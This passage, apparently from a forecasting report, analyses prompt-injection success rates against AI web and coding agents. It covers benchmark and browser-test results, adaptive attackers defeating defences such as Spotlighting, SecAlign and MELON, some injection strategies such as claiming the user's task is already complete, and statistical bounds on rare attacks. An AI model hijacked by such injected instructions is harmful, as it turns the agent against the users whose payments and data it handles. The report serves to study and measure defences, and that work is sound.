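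The overall score understates the risk for web agents. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, the category closest to browsing, where the probability of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The benchmark has no separate browser category, and Anthropic doesn't break the scores down by type of harm, so the scores don't show whether payments are harder to hijack than, say, file deletion.

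The right value of k depends on the attacker. The one-attempt score is appropriate when an agent encounters a single injection from the benchmark's collection. If an attacker has a copy of the agent and can try 15 injections in private before using one on customers, the 15-attempt score is the better measure.

### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic's own browser test is closer to the subject of this forecast. For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic placed professional red-teamers' attacks in 129 simulated web environments and made ten attempts in each, using Claude Cowork, its product for office work. A program in each environment checked whether the attack succeeded. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack, so the result measures s, the success rate per encounter, but not exposure.

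With thinking on and no safeguards, 3.70% of attack attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 81 environments. Anthropic then repeated the test with auto mode, its strongest set of safeguards, which screens what the agent reads and blocks dangerous actions. No attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and one out of 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8.

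Anthropic later tested Fable 5.1 with 110 environments and attacks that it had first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.09% against Opus 5 on this version of the test. With auto mode on, no attacks succeeded against either model, though one succeeded against an earlier model, Fable 5.

All 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in ten environments, where Anthropic had made 100 attempts in total. The success rate was therefore 29% in those ten and zero in the other 100 environments. An attacker who knew which kinds of page were vulnerable could succeed at about eleven times the published average rate. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated the scenarios low in severity, which limits the damage if the pattern holds in real use.

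Most of these failures occurred after an older model had taken over from Fable 5.1. The product has filters for dangerous requests about hacking and biology, and when one is triggered, an older model answers instead. That happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, but those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successes, all but one of them against Opus 4.8. The success rate was about 12% when an older model had taken over and under 1% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole attempt. A filter meant to prevent one kind of misuse had therefore made the agent easier to hijack. An attacker needs to beat only the weakest model that a product may switch to, whereas forecasters usually track the newest one.

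Anthropic also gives no browser results for customers who use Cowork with auto mode off. Cowork always screens incoming content, so the "without safeguards" results describe a configuration that no customer can get. These customers' risk presumably lies between those results and the results for auto mode, the safest option. The browser results omit how often auto mode blocks legitimate actions, which would affect whether people leave it on.

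The July result for Opus 5 is not directly comparable with the 1.4% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 with safeguards, because the earlier test allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and the later one allowed ten. Even the two 2026 browser tests use different environments. Comparing models within one test is much more reliable than comparing their scores across reports.

### More capable models are not always safer

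In the July browser test without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, succeeded 29.7% of the time. The rate for Sonnet 5, a cheaper and less capable model, was 0.93%. New models were not always harder to hijack than their predecessors. Using Anthropic's May figures for 129 environments, VentureBeat reported rates of 5.9% for Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6. Identical scores for Opus 4.8 suggest that the May and July environments were the same. If so, the success rate of attacks rose about fivefold from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and fell more than fiftyfold from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5.

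Weaker models are not consistently safer. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5. In a separate computer-use test, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, succeeding 0.82% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.25% of the time against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 was weak in Anthropic's browser test but fairly strong elsewhere, and a browser user could not have predicted that weakness from its coding score of 0.45%.

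The wider evidence that more capable models are more secure is also weak. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between models' scores on a test of PhD-level science questions and how often they were hijacked in the contest, so better-scoring models were hijacked slightly less often. With only 13 models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Zou and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2025. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than general ability, so a forecaster can't assume that agents will become secure simply because models keep getting smarter.

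Thinking has no consistent effect either. In July, it made Opus 4.8 easier to hijack in the browser (31.5% with thinking, 17.8% without) but harder to hijack in coding (7.03% with, 17.44% without). Some published figures were also wrong, because Gray Swan later found that thinking had been left on for the Claude 5 models in its coding and computer-use runs labelled "without thinking". Anthropic had reported 0.39% for Opus 5 without thinking in computer use, and the figure in the next report was 3.57%. The two runs also handled requests that triggered other filters differently, but the correction probably accounts for most of the change, since the rate with thinking fell slightly.

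The table gives the main 2026 results. Gray Swan ran the benchmark and the computer-use test, and Anthropic ran the browser tests. The table's Claude results are all for models with thinking on.

| Developer and model | Setting | Safeguards | Attempts allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Benchmark, July version | None | 1; 15 | 0.2%; 2.0% |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Benchmark, July version | Those of the public service, if any | 15 | 16.5% |
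| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Benchmark, July version | Those of the public service, if any | 1; 15 | 3.1%; 20.0% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Benchmark, larger version | None specific to injection | 1; 15 | 0.1%; 1.0% |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Benchmark, larger version | None specific to injection | 1; 15 | 0.4%; 4.8% |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Benchmark, larger version | Those of the public service, if any | 15 | 9.2% |
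| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Computer use, 14 scenarios | None specific to injection | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Browser, 129 environments | None | 10 per environment | 29.7% of attempts; 71 environments |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 5 | Browser, 129 environments | None | 10 per environment | 0.93% of attempts; 9 environments |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Browser, 129 environments | None | 10 per environment | 3.70% of attempts; 11 environments |
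| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Browser, 129 environments | Auto mode | 10 per environment | 0 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Browser, 110 environments | None specific to injection | 10 per environment | 2.64% of attempts; 10 environments |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Browser, 110 environments | Auto mode | 10 per environment | 0 |

The computer-use result in the table, two successes in 2,800 attempts, comes from an attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 14 scenarios. That training should make the test harder, but 14 scenarios are very few, and the difference between two successes and Opus 5's five could be chance. In coding, a stronger version of Gray Swan's attacker has since succeeded in nearly every scenario.

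Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the report. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes it as more resistant to injection. But the summary says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. In tests of coding and computer use, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Ignoring a malicious web page is a different skill from refusing a malicious user, so a model can improve at one without improving at the other.

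Anthropic says its cheaper models have improved as well. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. Anthropic markets the model for quick, repetitive work, so improving its security could protect many agents that don't run on a flagship model.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI and Google have published less that a forecaster can use. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. OpenAI gave the result as a robustness score, where higher is better. If this score is the share of attacks resisted, 0.99 corresponds to a 1% attack success rate, but only for those known attacks.

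VentureBeat found similar gaps in an earlier comparison. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI gave results on two injection benchmarks but did not separate browsers from other settings or show how the risk grew with repeated attempts. Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet and reported improvements over earlier models, but did not give absolute attack success rates by setting. If a model is described as twice as resistant as the last one, the attack success rate could have fallen from 60% to 30% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, and only the second would meet the payment company's limit of 1%.

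The number of hours spent on red teaming doesn't show how often attacks succeed. OpenAI reported that more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours red teaming the original GPT-5, but Wang and colleagues still hijacked shopping agents that ran on it. Their academic test is more independent than Anthropic's browser tests or Gray Swan's contests, but it covers 2025 models, and its result can't be compared directly with scores from a different set of attacks.

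A developer that publishes little about its safeguards may still have strong ones, and Anthropic's detailed figures could make its agents look worse than a competitor's only because readers can see their failures. Comparisons between developers therefore have to rely mainly on Gray Swan's benchmark, which tests models rather than finished browser products such as ChatGPT Atlas or Chrome with Gemini.

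## How test results change when attackers improve

The easiest way to forecast a date is to measure how fast scores on Gray Swan's benchmark are falling and extend the trend. That trend looked encouraging in July 2026, when The Decoder covered the new results in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security specialist Bruce Schneier was more guarded in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), writing that nobody can prevent the attack in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A forecaster has to work out how far progress on specific cases carries over to attacks that nobody has written yet.

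### A trend through two points

Anthropic published its system card for Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and the one for Opus 5 on 24 July, 57 days later. On the July version of the benchmark, the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. If it keeps falling at the same proportional rate, it halves every

h = 57 / log₂(5.5 / 2.0) = 57 / 1.46 ≈ 39 days

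Suppose the goal is 0.01%, the limit for the payment agent when attackers target 1 task in 10. Going from 2.0% to 0.01% is a 200-fold reduction, or log₂(200) ≈ 7.64 halvings. At 39 days per halving, that would take about 299 days, until 19 May 2027.

Even if attackers never improve, this date depends heavily on which models the forecaster compares. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and it scored 2.6% on the same benchmark. A forecaster who drew the line from Mythos 5 to Opus 5 would get a halving time of 119 days and a date in January 2029. Sonnet 5, which also came out before Opus 5, scored 5.9%, slightly worse than Opus 4.8. A line through two points always fits them perfectly, so a forecaster can't tell from the fit whether other models' scores lie far from the line.

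The date also depends on k. The payment limit applies to the success rate per encounter, so the one-attempt score is arguably the better match. That score fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, which puts the date in late January 2027. But Anthropic rounds these figures to one decimal place, so the true values could be from 0.45% to 0.55% and from 0.15% to 0.25%. With rounding alone, the date could fall between November 2026 and June 2027.

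A bigger problem is that Gray Swan tested both models with the same attacks, from the first quarter of 2026. The line therefore shows how quickly Anthropic's models got better at resisting a fixed set of attacks. Extending it to May 2027 assumes that thieves will still be using those attacks then.

The September version included attacks from the second quarter. If Opus 5 again scored 2.0% on the original 28 scenarios, the nine new ones must have averaged about 13.5% to bring its overall score to 4.8%. This estimate is rough because an older model answered some of Opus 5's requests in the September test. That probably made little difference, since Anthropic found that such substitutions did not raise the benchmark scores of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1.

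The September system card reports that a stronger attacker hijacked Opus 5 in nine attempts out of ten. Other results in the same card seemed to support the naive trend, which predicted a score of 1.0% for a model released on 1 September. Fable 5.1 scored exactly that on the harder version. Measured from Opus 5's new score of 4.8%, the halving time fell to 17 days, which would bring the forecast date forward to 24 December 2026.

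### The same models against a stronger attacker

Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, searches for attacks that work and learns from its results, with some guidance from human experts. In coding tests, it makes 200 attempts against each model in each of 40 scenarios. The older version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5 in September. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on a more varied set of attacks. When the model had no safeguards against injection, the new version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts and broke all 40 scenarios.

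The table gives both versions' results for models with thinking on. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios, out of 40, in which at least one attempt succeeded. Probes are filters that inspect what the agent reads before the model acts on it.

| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
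|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%; 7 | 0.09%; 5 | 19.47%; 36 | 15.76%; 35 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%; 27 | 0.39%; 11 | 90.93%; 40 | 18.21%; 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%; 31 | 2.05%; 18 | 56.87%; 38 | 12.80%; 36 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%; 31 | 2.42%; 20 | 86.87%; 40 | 34.09%; 39 |

Sonnet 5 gives the cleanest comparison. No older model answered in its place in the older attacker's test, and its score on that test was the same in July and September, which suggests that the scenarios and the older attacker had not changed. With the new attacker, Sonnet 5's hijack rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47%, about 65-fold. With thinking off, it rose from 0.15% to 40.30%, about 270-fold. A forecaster can't correct old scores for attacker progress by multiplying them all by one number, since even two settings of the same model need very different corrections.

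The ranking also changed. Opus 5 came second of the four models against the older attacker, with a score of 2.68%, and last against the stronger one. A buyer who had chosen it over Fable 5.1 because of that score would have picked the model that did worse against the stronger attacker.

The 90.93% is hard to interpret, partly because Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5, as coding tasks often trigger the hacking filter. This substitution probably explains why the older attacker's success rate on Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. It can't fully explain the stronger attacker's result, because that attacker also hijacked Opus 5 itself.

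The substitution affects the results much more for Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came when an older model was answering, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijack. This could reflect real progress, but it could also be partly because the most effective attacks tend to look like hacking and so go to the older model.

Gray Swan also trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, so it would presumably do worse on an unfamiliar task. Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model" and regards the test as a stress test, not a prediction. It points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

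For web agents, that defence is only partly convincing. A thief targeting hotel-booking agents can subscribe to the same product, build a copy of a travel page and practise attacks there. The thief won't know what each user has asked for, but can guess that many want a room for a few nights. The argument that developers can detect attackers is stronger, because the practice attempts run through the developer's servers, but it holds only if the developer is looking for them and can tell them apart from the activity of researchers and ordinary users.

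The probes blocked many of the new attacks, cutting the success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios within its 200 attempts. The coding test left out the other half of auto mode, a check on the agent's actions, so attacks may succeed less often against customers who have auto mode on.

Anthropic has published no browser test with a comparably improved attacker. Its September browser test reused attacks written for Opus 4.7, and only one of 4,400 attempts on four models succeeded with auto mode on. An attacker who could practise against auto mode might find other attacks that succeed.

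### Twelve defences that failed under adaptive attack

Gray Swan's result fits a wider pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its own rules. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

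Nasr and colleagues used four existing kinds of attack. In each, the attacker tries some text, measures how close it came to working, changes it and tries again. The first used mathematical signals from inside the model, the second used a language model they had trained to write attacks, the third used a search that repeatedly altered the most promising attempts, and the fourth used more than 500 people in an online contest. Earlier evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

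Some of the 12 defences change only the text the model receives. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. On a standard set of fixed attacks, attack success rates against these two were as low as 1%. The adaptive search raised both rates above 95%. Some of its attacks presented the harmful step as a requirement of the user's task, so keeping the agent focused on the task would not stop it from taking that step.

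Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. Against one such defence, Meta SecAlign, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Another, StruQ, failed in every case tested. Filters that scan for injections did only slightly better. The search beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time, the lowest figure that Nasr and colleagues reported for any of the defences.

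MELON is a defence that depends partly on attackers not knowing how it works. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the material and not from the user. Attackers who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time, so secrecy helped, but most attacks still succeeded.

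These percentages seem to be shares of test cases in which the attacker eventually succeeded. They are closer to the "40 out of 40 scenarios" in Gray Swan's test than to its 90.93% of attempts. A rise from 2% to 96% therefore doesn't mean that 96% of the injections a user might run into would succeed.

There are other reasons not to apply the figures directly to the products of late 2026. Nasr and colleagues tested research defences, mostly one at a time, on models from 2025 or earlier. Their search had access to each filter's confidence that it had found an attack, which a commercial product might hide. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. That effort matters a great deal for a forecast, because a defence that falls after a month of expert work protects people much better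 than one that falls in an afternoon, even if attacks eventually succeed against both 96% of the time.

On the other hand, testing with automated attacks may understate the danger. On a subset of the scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time. If people still have that advantage, a developer that tests only with automated attacks will miss some that a determined person would find.

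Similarly, image recognition researchers spent years publishing ways to stop altered pictures from fooling a model, and others regularly broke these defences with variations on simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues say that training gave meaningful protection only when the developer kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and then only against the type of attack used. Training like this could produce lasting gains for web agents too, but a fixed benchmark can't show whether a model has learned to resist new attacks or only to recognise old ones.

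### Three ways to measure a trend

A useful trend has to include progress on both sides. Suppose that developers' work alone would halve the attack success rate every 39 days, and attackers' work alone would double it every 60 days. While the rate is low, the net halving time is given by

1/h = 1/39 − 1/60

or about 111 days. Starting from 2.0% in July 2026, the rate would then reach 0.01% in November 2028, a year and a half later than the naive date. If attackers could double the rate in less than 39 days, it would rise and the date would never come.

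The 60-day figure is invented, because nobody has published a good estimate. Attackers may also improve in jumps. The new version of Shade raised Sonnet 5's hijack rate by about six doublings, which would cancel out nearly eight months of progress at the naive rate. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, since one figure comes from coding and the other from a mixed benchmark.

The simplest method is to keep the attacker fixed by running the same attacks, or the same attacking program, on every new model. Anyone can repeat the test, and a difference between two models can't come from a change in the attacker. Most of the available data come from such tests, including each version of Gray Swan's benchmark, the older Shade attacker and Anthropic's September browser test. The method measures developers' progress but not attackers', so a date based on it will usually be too early.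 Training on the test can also inflate scores. For example, a model trained on the attacks that its developer received from Gray Swan's second contest could improve its score without getting much better at resisting other attacks.

Tests with a fixed attacker are still useful for ruling out models. If old attacks continue to work on a new model, it is not ready for high-stakes use, whether or not attackers improve.

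In a test with a fixed budget and current tools, the tester gives the attacker the same resources each time, such as $10,000 or 100 hours of expert work, and the best methods available at the time of the test. The same budget allows stronger attacks as AI gets cheaper and attackers share techniques. Forecasters need the score from this test because the payment agent's 0.01% limit applies to the attackers that exist when the agent is used.

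Testers should also run the new tools on older models. The change in an old model's score then shows how much attackers have improved, and the gap between the old and new models shows how much developers have. The September coding tests come closest to this design, since they used two generations of attacker on the same four models, with 200 attempts per scenario. But the budget wasn't fixed, because Gray Swan trained the newer attacker for longer, and Anthropic doesn't say what either version cost. The tests also cover only one step of attacker progress and don't show how long it took. The results are enough to reject the naive trend, but not to replace the invented 60 days with a measured figure.

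Anthropic said in September that the stronger attacker would become its main coding benchmark, which could eventually produce a series of results. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card. A forecaster needs the actual hijack rate, because "about as well as Opus 5" could mean 90% even if those tests included the stronger attacker. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and that model's system card is the next place to look. It has a section on prompt injection, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A second result would be comparable only if Gray Swan had kept the same attacker, scenarios and number of attempts, and Anthropic had said how often an older model answered.

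A developer can offer a reward for a working attack and record how much it has to pay to get one, instead of measuring how often attacks succeed. If skilled people try for months and nobody claims a $10,000 reward, finding an attack probably costs more than that. If someone claims it within a day, the agent is not safe for any use in which a thief could gain more than $10,000.

This usefully measures security in the same unit as the losses. For the provider with a $200 payment cap and the ability to stop all its agents within an hour, those limits kept the damage on its bad day to about 4,200 hijacks and $830,000. A thief who had to spend $1 million to find the attack would lose money. Without those limits, the same attack could bring in $500 million, and hardly any plausible reward would be high enough to show that the agent was safe. A high price should also lower the exposure rate, because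 thieves will go after easier targets.

Rewards for successful attacks can make an agent look more or less secure than it is. A reward may go unclaimed because few capable people tried for it, or because those who found an attack sold it to criminals for more. Other people work for the reputation and accept less than their time is worth, so a claimed reward can understate the cost of an attack. Developers should therefore publish the size of the reward, the number of participants, the hours they spent and the time until the first success, and should keep the rules the same from one model to the next.

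The fixed budget is the best of these methods for forecasting the attack success rate. Rewards are more informative about theft, where the attacker has to make a profit, than about private records, which a stalker or a foreign government may pay almost any amount for.

Some data on rewards exist. Gray Swan's contests award prizes for many successes over a few weeks, so the prizes don't set a price for a single attack. Anthropic has also run live bug bounties in which participants attacked its newest model directly, and it reported the results in system cards published before Opus 5's. In July, it was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5. The injection section of the September card has no bounty results for Opus 5 or Fable 5.1.

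## What a low or zero attack rate proves

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 environments in Anthropic's July 2026 browser test with auto mode on. The Decoder correctly reported a 0% attack success rate for that test, but the result does not show that the rate in similar environments is below 0.01%, the payment agent's limit when attackers target 1 task in 10. Even if the true rate were 0.1%, ten times that limit, there would probably still be no successful attacks in a test of this size.

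### The rule of three

Suppose attackers can hijack an agent in a fraction p of all scenarios of some kind, and a tester draws n of those scenarios at random. The probability that the agent resists in all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

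p ≈ 3 / n

If no attack succeeds in n scenarios, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 129 scenarios the bound is 2.3%, so attackers might still be able to hijack the agent in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. The true rate may be far lower, but the test is too small to show that with 95% confidence.

In the same test, one attack succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 with auto mode on. One success in 129 scenarios gives an upper bound of 3.6%. The two agents could therefore be equally secure, even though one had no successful attacks and the other had one.

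Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent trials with no successful attacks. Showing that it meets the payment agent's stricter limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000, more than 230 times the number of scenarios in the July test. The aviation standard for catastrophic failures implied a limit of one in a million at the lower exposure rate, which would take about three million trials to show.

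An agent that only just meets a limit of 0.01% will usually fail a test that requires 30,000 trials without a hijack, because its chance of passing is 5%. If its true rate is 0.001%, the chance is 74%. Agents will therefore probably meet the limit well before anyone demonstrates that they do, and a forecast's resolution criteria should specify which date counts.

The bound also applies only to scenarios like those in the test. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine dimensions along which prompt injections differ and uses them to compare nine benchmarks, most of which cover only a small region of the possible attacks. Adding 30,000 scenarios from the same region would tighten the bound for that region but give no information about attacks outside it.

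### What repeated attempts reveal

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the probability of at least one success within k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, the success rate rose much more slowly than this. The table compares the formula's predictions with the figures The Decoder reported and with the predictions of a slightly more complicated model, explained below.

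| Attempts | Same chance in every scenario | Two kinds of scenario | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% |

The third column shows the expected results if each attack had a 7.5% chance of working in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. These results match all three reported figures to within half a percentage point. The simple formula overstates the danger of repeated attempts whenever some scenarios are harder to attack than others, because a scenario in which 50 attacks have failed is probably one of the harder ones.

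Newer models show the same pattern. For 15 attempts, the formula predicts 3.0% for Opus 5 and 7.2% for Opus 4.8, while Schneier quotes 2.0% and 5.5%.

The two-group model fits well, but it need not be right. It implies that attackers would still succeed in only 63% of scenarios after 1,000 attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that success rates vary smoothly between cases, following what statisticians call a Beta distribution. For a large number of attempts N, this gives

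success within N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C and α depend on the spread of the success rates. The lower α is, the more slowly extra attempts pay off. In tests of jailbreaks, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success within 1,000, and were wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

For Opus 4.5, the share of scenarios in which no attack had succeeded fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100. That implies a power-law exponent α of about 0.25, and extending the curve gives a success rate of 79% within 1,000 attempts. The projected rise from 63% at 100 attempts to 79% at 1,000 comes from scenarios in which attacks succeed very rarely. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that a curve of this form appears only if enough cases have success rates close to zero. A hundred attempts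 can't distinguish a scenario with a success rate that low from a safe one.

Both models assume that attempts within a scenario are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than either predicts.

### Many attacks, few independent trials

Because successes cluster in certain scenarios, the 1,290 attempts in the July test amount to fewer than 1,290 independent trials. Survey researchers, who face the same problem when they interview several people in one household, estimate the effective sample size as

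n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of attempts in the same scenario, which is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

We can estimate ρ from the July test of Opus 5 without safeguards, because unlike the test with auto mode, it had successes. All of the roughly 48 successes came in 11 of the 129 environments. Even if they were spread as evenly as possible among those 11, ρ would be about 0.35 and the effective sample size about 300. If safeguards leave the clustering unchanged, the absence of successes with auto mode implies an upper bound of about 1% per attempt, instead of the 0.23% that 1,290 independent trials would give. An upper bound of 1% is about equal to the payment agent's limit at the lower exposure rate and 100 times its limit at the higher one.

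An older result shows how misleading a count of attempts can be. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 4.5 with thinking on, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts per scenario and never succeeded. The reported percentages suggest 14 scenarios, which would mean about 2,800 failed attempts. Treating those attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the attack success rate, whereas counting only the 14 scenarios gives an upper bound of 19%. With thinking off, the attacker succeeded in 28.6% of the scenarios, which would be four of the 14.

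Attacks can also duplicate each other across scenarios. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) compared two automated tools that write injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies against methods neither had seen. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

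PISmith's collection also led to a weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons, which used a different model or training method. This evidence is limited because the final tests had only 40 tasks. The main result is 19 hijacks against 11, and the other comparisons differed by only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, also points out that simple attacks had already worked on all 40 tasks, which makes the test unusually hard.

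The attacks themselves provide more direct evidence of duplication. He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked, grouped the descriptions into strategies, and measured how well those strategies explained a separate set of attacks. For both tools, the score stopped improving early, even as the tools found more successful attacks. They often reworded the same trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already complete. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these rewarded differences in wording.

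Suppose an agent resists 7,132 attacks that use only 20 independent strategies. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.04% on the attack success rate if each attack counts as a separate trial, but the bound rises to about 14% if each strategy does. Testers should therefore publish the number of distinct techniques they tried as well as the number of attempts. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents another automated attacker, treats diversity of techniques as a separate goal from the success rate.

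### Estimating the attacks nobody has found

Counting techniques also makes it possible to estimate how many are missing. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to do this while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once, f₁, among n observations:

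probability that the next observation is a new type ≈ f₁ / n

If many types have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared at all. Chao1, a related formula from ecology, estimates the number of missing types as roughly f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once and f₂ is the number that have appeared exactly twice.

Suppose red-teamers collect 1,000 successful attacks and sort them into 60 techniques, of which 12 appear once and six appear twice. The chance that the next successful attack uses a new technique is about 1.2%, and about 12 techniques remain undiscovered. If attacks originally succeeded 3.7% of the time and the developer blocked all 60 known techniques, the same mix of attacks would still succeed about 0.04% of the time (3.7% × 1.2%). That is four times the payment agent's stricter limit, and attackers would soon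 switch to the techniques that still worked.

Software testers already use these formulas in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme set out the approach in *STADS* (2018). In one test of an image-processing program, 447 of the execution paths found in the first 12 hours had appeared only once in 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After another 12 hours, it had fallen to 0.8 in a million.

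The estimated number of missing paths was much less reliable. At 12 hours, with 70 paths seen twice, the Chao1 formula estimated that about 1,400 paths were undiscovered. After a week, the fuzzer had found only about 450 more, and the estimate of what remained had fallen to 16.

For prompt injection, the hardest part may be deciding what counts as a type of attack. If testers treat every rewording as a new type, almost every type appears only once and the estimate is close to 100%. The estimate falls to zero if they use a few broad categories, because no category appears only once. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes the first problem in a different setting, where grouping texts by shared words counts paraphrases as different types and inflates the estimate.

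The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that each observation is an independent draw from a process that stays the same. Red-teamers and modern fuzzers violate this assumption because they build on what works. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that standard estimates then substantially understate the risk, because the chance of finding a given bug rises as the search learns. A tester who trusts these estimates might stop testing even though reaching the target risk level would take orders of magnitude longer. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) found that the Good–Turing estimate greatly overstates the risk when one rare input reveals many new parts of a program at once.

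Even when the assumptions hold, the method can't confirm very small rates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a general guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / n)

An attack rate estimated from 30,000 observations could be off by up to 2.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to 0.01 points would take about 2.6 billion observations. The actual error is often much smaller than this worst case, but the estimate is better suited to deciding whether to continue red teaming than to certifying a payment agent.

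### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

Testers learn more from a test in which every attack fails if they measure how close each attack came to working. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given input produces the unwanted behaviour. A model's output is partly random, so an injection that fails once might succeed in 1 of the next 1,000 runs.

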